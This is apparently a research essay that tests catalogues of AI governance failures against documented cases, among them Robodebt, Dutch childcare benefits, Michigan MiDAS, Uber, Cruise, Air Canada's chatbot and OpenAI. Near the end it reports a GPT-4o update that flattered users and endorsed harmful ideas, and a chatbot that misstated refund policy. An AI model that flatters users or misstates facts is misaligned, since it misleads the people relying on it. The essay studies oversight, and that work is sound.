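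*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the user still bearing some of it. The vendor that already knew from another city that its model misread shift pay would bear a large share. It is less clear how often real suppliers are in this position. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented few of the actual relationships between organisations in these chains, so the argument about power is much more developed than the evidence for it.

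### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job candidates, comes closer to a test. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have needed independent bias audits (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave a lot to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave some past data out of the audit if they disclose this.

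The employer first decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

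Some of the other employers may have used no such software, some may have decided that theirs didn't count, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and do not accuse the employers of breaking the law.

Nearly all the audits that employers published reported impact ratios above 0.8. An *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and American discrimination cases often treat anything lower as a warning sign. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result had more reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why the published ratios were so high.

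In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city department that enforces the law relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

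Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law in particular, because candidates learn about a tool mainly from the employer's notice. An employer that decides its tool is out of scope posts no notice, so its candidates have no reason to complain.

The case fits the argument about incentives fairly well, since staying silent cost employers less than an audit and nearly all of them did so. But it doesn't establish anyone's motives. The city may have defined the tools narrowly to please employers or to keep the law workable. Nobody obviously gained from the misdirected calls, which look like an ordinary broken escalation path that better instructions for helpline staff would fix.

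A careful reader with a catalogue could also have spotted the weakness before the law took effect, because the rules show that employers classify their own tools. But the reader could not have used the catalogue to predict how many employers would stay silent. The city could discourage silence by requiring every large employer to file a statement, even if only to say that it uses no such tool. Inspectors could then find false statements.

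### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He knew the rules well, having led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

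Robinson explained why he quit OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He also told NPR's Scott Simon that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

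OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving the live monitoring of its models and making sure they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, Constantin reports, it shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when an earlier safety executive left. A company in that position that shelves a launch is evidently not responding to commercial pressure alone.

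Robinson's complaint resembles one Jan Leike made when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare) and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). A reviewer with a checklist would have found a safety team, two senior leaders and a public commitment of resources. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The merger could give safety staff more influence over research or less, and we can't tell which from an organisation chart.

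People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and they have interests too. Some online critics quoted by 爱范儿 wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose their shareholdings, because they suspected that people discover their principles once they are rich enough to act on them. That could help explain why Robinson left when he did, but it wouldn't show whether he was right.

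Robinson also supports the incentives view less clearly than it first appears. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Much of that consists of roles and procedures, which a catalogue can cover, though he insists that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

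### What an auditor can see and repair

An auditor can check in an afternoon whether a document names someone with the authority to suspend a model. The auditor would need meeting minutes, emails or a candid witness to find out why it names nobody, and the officials themselves may not be sure. The benefits office first lost its decision-maker through a careless reorganisation. In the councillor's version, the gap survived because it suited people. The documents could look identical whether the cause was carelessness or self-interest, and the first step in repairing the gap would be the same.

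Explanations that appeal to interests are also too easy to produce afterwards. Someone can say that a company leaves responsibility vague because that is convenient, names a junior manager to have someone to blame, or names a senior executive for show. Because this reasoning fits every arrangement, it can't predict which one a company will choose.

The councillor's proposal suggests a fairer test. If a gap is accidental, it should close soon after somebody points it out and offers a cheap fix. If it stays open for a year and the same people keep finding objections, it more likely remains because it suits them. Researchers could also compare contracts to see whether those that are precise about ownership and payment are vague only about liability. Neither test depends on knowing anyone's motives.

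Still, a fix that leaves the incentives unchanged may not last. The city could give the head of benefits clear authority to suspend the model but also judge her performance by how much money the model saves. She would then have a strong reason not to suspend it.

### Adding "commercial pressure" to the list

Commercial pressure is too broad to be much use as a failure mode, so adding an entry for it to a catalogue, much like the "profit prioritisation" of Nguyen and colleagues, would do little to answer this argument. Nearly every company is under commercial pressure, including those whose oversight works, so a reviewer would select it for almost every case. Public agencies face similar pressures, such as the savings that governments expected from Robodebt.

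Pressure fits better in the cause column of a failure mode and effects analysis, where the team leader's targets already appeared. Each entry has to be specific enough to check. A reviewer could ask whether the person who can stop a launch earns a bonus for launching on time, whether a vendor's contract forbids the vendor to share known faults, whether a firm decides for itself if a rule applies to it, and whether a safety team controls the resources it was promised. The reviewer could answer most of these questions from documents, and the last two would have revealed the weakness in New York's law and the trouble with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

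Power is harder to add to a catalogue, because it also affects who fills the catalogue in. A director who doesn't want warnings is unlikely to say so in a self-assessment, and a vendor that can refuse an audit can withhold its contracts from the reviewer. An office could ask the right questions about incentives and still get useless answers unless an outsider had the right to see the documents.

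## Whether the categories fit documented failures in public agencies

Outsiders sometimes get to see the documents. An Australian royal commission can compel officials to hand over papers and testify, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Dutch parliamentary committees questioned ministers and officials about the childcare benefits affair. Lawsuits and official reviews revealed a fair amount about a Michigan system that accused unemployed people of fraud.

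We can test the most common entries in the catalogues against these cases. Was it unclear who had the authority to decide? Was there an escalation path, and did it fail? Was anyone held accountable for the result?

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on those fortnightly amounts. Robodebt, which began in 2015, compared these reports with the tax office's annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department asked them to prove that they had reported everything. Anyone who failed to do so got a demand for repayment.

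Suppose a student works for half the tax year, earns A$13,000, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her income averages A$500 a fortnight over the full year, so the system calculates A$500 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and ran the scheme, could have known how badly averaging worked. Its 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Averaging was not always wrong, and staff had occasionally used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement and when other evidence suggested a steady income. Robodebt used it on people who had not replied, and about 60% of recipients in a 2015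 pilot did not reply.

### What happened to the legal advice

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. Officials from Human Services described their idea to staff there in October 2014, at meetings with no agenda or minutes. The Social Services staff disliked the idea and asked their department's lawyers, who advised that a debt based on "smoothing" income over a year might not be consistent with the law. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

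The objections arrived in January 2015, and Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services who oversaw the proposal, sent them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The next draft of the brief for the minister no longer mentioned averaging, smoothing or any need to change the law. After more exchanges between the departments, however, the version that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed on 20 February said that the law would have to change.

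A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. By then officials had rewritten the proposal again. In the new version they did not mention averaging, and they promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The department expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had received the legal advice and later agreed that it was unequivocal. She told the Royal Commission that she thought Human Services had dropped averaging. The Commission accepted that she did not know otherwise when the proposal went to Cabinet, but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely how the scheme could work without averaging. Human Services had resisted her department's advice, and the minister wanted the proposal to go ahead.

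### Warnings after the launch

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed that the new process did not collect the information staff needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her director. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official. Her concerns reached Campbell, but the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them.

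Staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the pilot's results, but a November 2015 email records that Withnell had decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish why. Campbell may have preferred to hear the results orally, or her staff may have been afraid to give her bad news.

By January 2017 newspapers and welfare groups were criticising the scheme almost daily. Human Services paused it to fix practical problems, then resumed it with averaging still in place. The department's minister, Alan Tudge, made several improvements, including a manual step before staff calculated a debt by averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision on the basic design, but pointed out that he could have investigated the problems and raised them with a more senior minister.

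That month an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging. Human Services had never obtained any. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because the advice might reveal to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman had just opened an investigation. Social Services left the 2014 legal advice out of its first response to him and later said it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

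Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, which ruled against income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued despite these rulings. Advice from outside lawyers gave the Department of Social Services another chance to stop it, but the advice stayed in draft. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that the department's secretary said she first heard of the advice in November 2019.

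Most of the harm from Robodebt came after the warnings were public. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission gives 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751, or 81% of the total, under later versions of the scheme. The government stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for debts only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful.

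### The cost, and who answered for it

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Iyer's higher figure of about A$1.76 billion is for the unlawful debts the government raised, some of which people had not paid. Robodebt was meant to save money, but it had cost the government A$565 million by the time of the Royal Commission's report, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

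The harm to people is harder to quantify. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people with alleged debts had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

Officials faced consequences slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of civil servants, found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. According to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, the anti-corruption commission argued that it could not impose sanctions or add to the Royal Commission's recommendations. After an inspector found that the anti-corruption commission's head had mishandled a conflict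 of interest, it reconsidered and opened an investigation in April 2025.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report in March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by deliberately misleading Social Services officials in 2015 about averaging, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and neither will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The Commission relied heavily on their admissions at its own hearings, which prosecutors cannot legally use in a criminal trial.

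### Two inquiries that read the same events differently

The two commissions worked from much of the same evidence but disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the proposal no longer required new legislation when a brief he had signed a month earlier said it did. It concluded that because he did not ask, he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought Morrison could reasonably rely on his officials. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and the Cabinet committee held meetings of four to six hours over several weeks. Ministers mostly read short summaries and trusted departments to have checked the rest. If Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and that it was lawful. The Anti-Corruption Commission also found that staff had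 long used averaging as a last resort, after looking for better information. The Royal Commission, however, had rejected Morrison's evidence about such a practice as untrue.

The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell meant to mislead Cabinet, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found only that he meant to mislead his colleagues at Social Services. It reasoned that by late February two of his own staff might have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

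These differences affect how someone would code the case, even though both accounts draw on largely the same documents. In the Royal Commission's account, a warning reached the minister and he did nothing when it disappeared, which is a failure by someone with decision authority. In the later account, his officials effectively withdrew the warning and gave him no reason to notice, which is a broken escalation path.

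### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model's output did not include the reasons for a high score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

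The model caused only part of the harm. An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. The tax authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay the entire year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments.

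In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo about one of these groups of parents. She called the authority's conduct reprehensible and recommended compensation. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman had also recommended compensation for the group in August 2017, so the managers heard much the same thing from inside and outside within five months. (In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.)

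A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, the tax authority, the parliament that had passed such a strict law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and led the next government. Prosecutors decided that same month not to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so one public body paid another. A broader parliamentary inquiry warned in February 2024 that something similar could happen again.

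### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers'. One of its rules, which resembled Robodebt's, spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could seem to have hidden earnings. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If nobody answered within about ten days, it could record fraud without any human involvement. The person then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

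The agency later reviewed its decisions from the following two years. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. (An earlier review of 22,427 of these cases found that 93% were wrong.) Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Human review may have reduced errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed to begin with. Either way, the agency could hardly present human review as a safeguard when almost half of the findings involving staff were wrong.

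The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and refunded money to many claimants. The state resisted claims for damages until Michigan's Supreme Court let them go ahead in 2022, and then settled for US$20 million. No inquiry like Australia's traced which managers had received warnings and when, so the case provides much more evidence about error rates than about escalation.

### The three questions

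| Question | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was decision authority unclear? | Mostly no. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the department was able to pause it in January 2017. One department ran it while another was responsible for the law. | Partly. Managers could have compensated parents, but the authority believed the law left no room for smaller repayments. | Apparently not. The agency introduced the automatic findings and later stopped them. |
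| Did an escalation path exist and fail? | Several existed. Some warnings got stuck, but others reached senior officials, who set them aside. | Yes. The legal adviser's memo reached managers, who did not follow it. | The public record is too thin to tell. Claimants' right to reply often failed because they never saw the questionnaire. |
| Did anyone answer for the result? | The government paid, and two officials face findings of corruption. No prosecution followed from those findings. | The government resigned and the tax authority paid a fine. Prosecutors did not investigate. | The state paid a settlement, years later. |

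"Unclear decision authority" describes all three cases poorly. Australia is closest to the opposite, because authority there was clear but misused. Human Services showed that it could stop averaging when it paused the scheme in January 2017, but it used that power to improve the letters and the website. If a reviewer had named an owner for Robodebt in 2015, it would probably have been Withnell or Campbell, and naming either of them would probably have changed little.

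The division between the two Australian departments does fit the catalogues. The officials who understood the law worked in a different department from those who ran the scheme, who did not want to hear about the law. But Social Services could have insisted that the proposal include a sentence about legislation, because its minister took the proposal to Cabinet and its officials helped to prepare it.

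In the Dutch case, the problem was closer to a mistake about authority. Officials, and for years the courts, thought the law required them to demand full repayment. A catalogue entry for cases where nobody has authority would not cover officials who have it but believe they don't.

### When the warning arrives

"Weak escalation path" covers at least four different things that happened in Australia. The brief on the pilot and the outside lawyers' draft never reached the secretaries of their departments. Someone removed the objection to averaging from the Cabinet proposal as the proposal moved up. Taylor's email reached the right person but changed nothing. According to the Royal Commission, Wilson avoided a question because she might have had to act on the answer.

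Only the first of these is a weak path in the ordinary sense, and each needs a different remedy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, which might help another compliance officer whose supervisor ignores her. It would have done little for Taylor, who had already reached the secretary. The Commission also recommended that officials attach any legal advice to every version of a budget proposal that goes to other departments or ministers. This addresses the editing, because the minister will have the advice itself even if someone softens the summary.

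It is much harder to write a rule for a warning that a powerful person reads and sets aside. One option is to send the warning to a second person who has no stake in the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission argues for a similar check, in which an independent lawyer gives a written opinion before Cabinet considers any such measure. It thinks Cabinet would very likely not have approved Robodebt without new legislation, if at all, had officials sought competent independent advice in 2015. This is probably right, since the Solicitor-General's advice ended the practice so quickly in 2019.

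Staff also need to believe they can speak safely. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an employee of Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, said the agency had mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission. If her allegation is true, such treatment could deter other staff from using an escalation path that looks fine on paper.

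### Forums that existed and did not work

Robodebt had plenty of forums in 2017 under Bovens's definition of accountability. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, an Ombudsman could investigate, and ministers answered to Parliament. The Royal Commissioner called it disheartening that bodies like these had not hindered the scheme at all.

The tribunal and the Ombudsman failed for different reasons. The tribunal could correct only one debt at a time, and nobody had to draw a general conclusion from its rulings. The Royal Commission recommended publishing such decisions and bringing the significant ones to senior officials. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but relied on the departments to answer honestly. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on officials to assist him, along with stronger powers to obtain information. A catalogue entry such as "no forum can question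 the agency" fits neither case. A more accurate entry for the Ombudsman would be that the forum depends on the agency it is questioning for its evidence.

Governments and agencies paid in all three countries, mostly with public money, so "nobody answered for it" is also too simple. Individual officials faced fewer consequences, and in Australia many of them came after the officials had left their jobs. The Royal Commission noted this difficulty and recommended that the law allow disciplinary findings against former officials and heads of agencies.

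### Pressure or incompetence

Robodebt is some of the best evidence for the view that incentives matter more than categories. The Royal Commission described a strong drive for savings, a minister who had made his wishes clear, and staff who felt they had to "just get it done". A lawyer or manager who pressed the legal problem would have been opposing what everyone above them wanted.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blames pressure and an unrealistic timetable for Withnell's conduct, but puts "profound ignorance" of welfare law in the responsible branch first among the causes. It quotes the Federal Court judge who approved the settlement, who thought that "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Both commissions accepted that two of the officials who designed the scheme honestly believed it was lawful. An account of the scheme has to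 include both mistakes, to cover these two officials, and interests, to cover a deputy secretary who misled the Ombudsman.

### Arithmetic, not machine learning

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not a model trained on data. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says that the scheme "was not technically an AI system" but that the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation may still be relevant to AI regulation. Iyer argues that the failure has the same structure whether a formula or a trained model produces the estimate.

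For questions of authority, escalation and accountability, the difference matters little. The officials who removed the mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal could also have removed the mention of a neural network. Robodebt also shows that a system can go on harming people for years without being opaque, since anyone with a payslip and a calculator could see what was wrong.

But the warnings about Robodebt were unusually good because its formula was simple. A lawyer could compare it with the statute, the department could check its results by hand, and Taylor could explain the problem in an email. With a trained model, a caseworker might notice only that many of the flagged people seemed honest, which is much easier for a manager to dismiss. Robodebt therefore can't show how well warnings would get through if nobody could say exactly what was wrong. It also can't test catalogue entries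 about vendors who update a model without telling anyone, or about performance that declines as the world changes.

The Dutch risk model is the only one of the three systems known to have learned from data, and the people reviewing its scores had no explanation for them. But much of the harm came from a strict law and a team of human investigators. The three cases therefore support categories for automated decisions in government generally, but provide little evidence about what is new about AI.

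### Only the gravest cases get an inquiry

Governments set up royal commissions and parliamentary inquiries after disasters. If officials had dropped averaging after the legal advice of 2014, there would have been no Robodebt and no inquiry with its 958,000 documents. There would also be no inquiry into any agency whose managers read a memo like Palmen's and acted on it.

This especially affects the finding about ignored warnings. A scheme usually has to run for years before it does enough harm to prompt a major inquiry, and it is unlikely to last that long if somebody in charge heeds the first warning. Cases with inquiries will therefore include many ignored warnings, even if most agencies respond sensibly. Hindsight bias can also make those warnings look clearer than they were. The cases can show that a category is missing from a catalogue, as they do for warnings that senior people read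 and ignored, but they can't show how common that failure is. To estimate that, researchers would need similar access to agencies that abandoned or repaired a scheme early.

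## Whether the categories fit documented failures in companies

Companies rarely face a royal commission. When a company's AI system does harm, the fullest account may come from accident investigators or a court, but it often comes from the company itself or lawyers it hired. The records of the six cases below vary greatly in quality, and one can be used to answer only the question about accountability.

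### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and attributes both to an inadequate safety culture.

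Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations was supposed to assess that risk on top of other duties. This is about as clear a real example as one could find of "no clear owner", a category that appears on many lists of governance failures.

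Uber's weak supervision of its operators is harder to find on a list of failure modes. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried one employee to watch the road and another to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera pointed at each operator, but managers seldom checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but an operator driving alone had no colleague in the car to see her using her phone. By removing the second person, Uber probably also lost many of the reports that would have prompted managers to check the footage.

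The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash, although she had driven the route 73 times. A reviewer who checked each control separately would have found a camera, a reporting policy and a ban on phones. Leveson's method is meant to catch this sort of interaction between controls.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mentions 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash. Most were minor rear-end collisions, so they are weak evidence of normalisation of deviance. Arizona's authorities had not asked any self-driving company for safety information.

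Authority to stop the tests was clear enough. Uber halted them the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Accountability is more complicated. The NTSB can question a company and publish a judgement, but its investigations don't assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Arizona prosecutors later charged the operator but not Uber. Visual Expert criticises the NTSB for naming the operator in its probable cause when many of the contributing factors were organisational. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this case well, although the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

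When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It also installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Before the crash, someone with an ordinary catalogue could have proposed the safety department and the right to ask for a halt.

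### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of them. According to Cruise, the taxi could not avoid hitting her, but it mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. The governance failure came afterwards, when Cruise explained the crash to regulators.

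Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees, reviewed 200,000 documents, and blamed much of what went wrong on "a failure of leadership" (SFist, 2024). In several meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing that part. The firm found that the staff "did not verbally point out these facts" (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Cruise also kept giving the media incomplete information.

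The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, CBT News reports. Cruise at first believed regulators had seen the relevant part of the video, according to Fortune (2024). The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

Most catalogues describe escalation upwards within an organisation. At Cruise, the important path ran from the company to its regulators, and staff relied on a video when one spoken sentence would have been enough. Like the Ombudsman in the Robodebt case, the regulators depended on evidence from the organisation they were questioning. A catalogue entry for this dependence would cover both cases, even though an official deliberately misled the Ombudsman and Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's staff meant to mislead anyone.

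Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding on intent. But the report was unflattering, and a judge at the California regulator ordered Cruise to submit it with its settlement proposal, according to Cruise's filing. It would be inaccurate to say that nobody answered for the failure, since the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, and Cruise's co-founders and nine other leaders lost their jobs or resigned.

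The case also illustrates a problem with coding incidents from news stories. Luu read five articles about the Quinn Emanuel report, then skimmed the report, and concluded that four of the articles were probably written by people who had not read it. Someone who coded Cruise from those articles might have recorded a cover-up, or missed the lack of coordination.

### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while looking for a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

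The Canadian lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal found the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. According to Law360, the tribunal used the well-known phrase "a separate legal entity" to summarise what the airline's argument about the chatbot amounted to "in effect", so Air Canada may never have put it that way.

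Iyer used this case to illustrate failures of ownership. Air Canada did try to avoid responsibility, but within 15 months of the original booking a forum had questioned the airline, judged it and made it pay. By Bovens's definition, accountability worked, though only for one customer and a small sum.

The tribunal did not need to find out who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot or whether other customers had already complained, so a coder who recorded "unclear decision authority" or "weak escalation" for this case would be guessing.

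### Warnings that lost the argument

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users excessively. Some users complained that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI later explained how the update had passed its checks. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off but didn't specifically mention flattery. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

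OpenAI's managers therefore had to decide whether to act on the testers' impressions and hold back the update "despite positive evaluations and A/B test results", in the company's words, quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*. (An A/B test gives different users different versions and compares how they respond.) They released the update, a decision that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake in the affair.

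Neither "unclear decision authority" nor "weak escalation path" describes this failure. The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers before the launch, when they could still have stopped it. They gave more weight to quantitative results, but none of the evaluations measured flattery, so good results could not resolve the testers' doubts. Similarly, the benefits office's monthly report included the money saved but no information about shift workers.

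According to Franzen, OpenAI responded by formally treating problems with a model's personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating invented facts) as possible reasons to block an update. It also accepted that numbers alone are not always the best guide. The change was sensible, because a better way for testers to pass on their concerns would have made no difference. But OpenAI still has to judge which concerns justify a delay, and this is difficult because it would release very few updates if it delayed every one that felt slightly off to somebody.

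A second warning at OpenAI came before a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Decoder reports that an automated system had flagged messages describing gun violence and passed them to staff, and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The company decided that the messages did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

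The details of this discussion come from company sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, and the police have confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of staff debated whether to make a report and decided against it. Futurism reports that employees recommended warning the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI did not dispute this when asked.

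If Futurism is right, the case resembles the GPT-4o launch, because people with authority received a warning and rejected it. If Fortune is right, the staff who had seen the messages applied the company's rule themselves. Either way, the rule had a serious weakness because it required *imminent* danger. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the rule would probably have excluded even a clear sign of a plan to attack months later.

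A looser rule would also have drawbacks. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and reporting them all would send police to many harmless people. To judge OpenAI's threshold fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar accounts the company had banned and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. Without those figures, hindsight bias makes this warning look clearer than it may have looked in June 2025.

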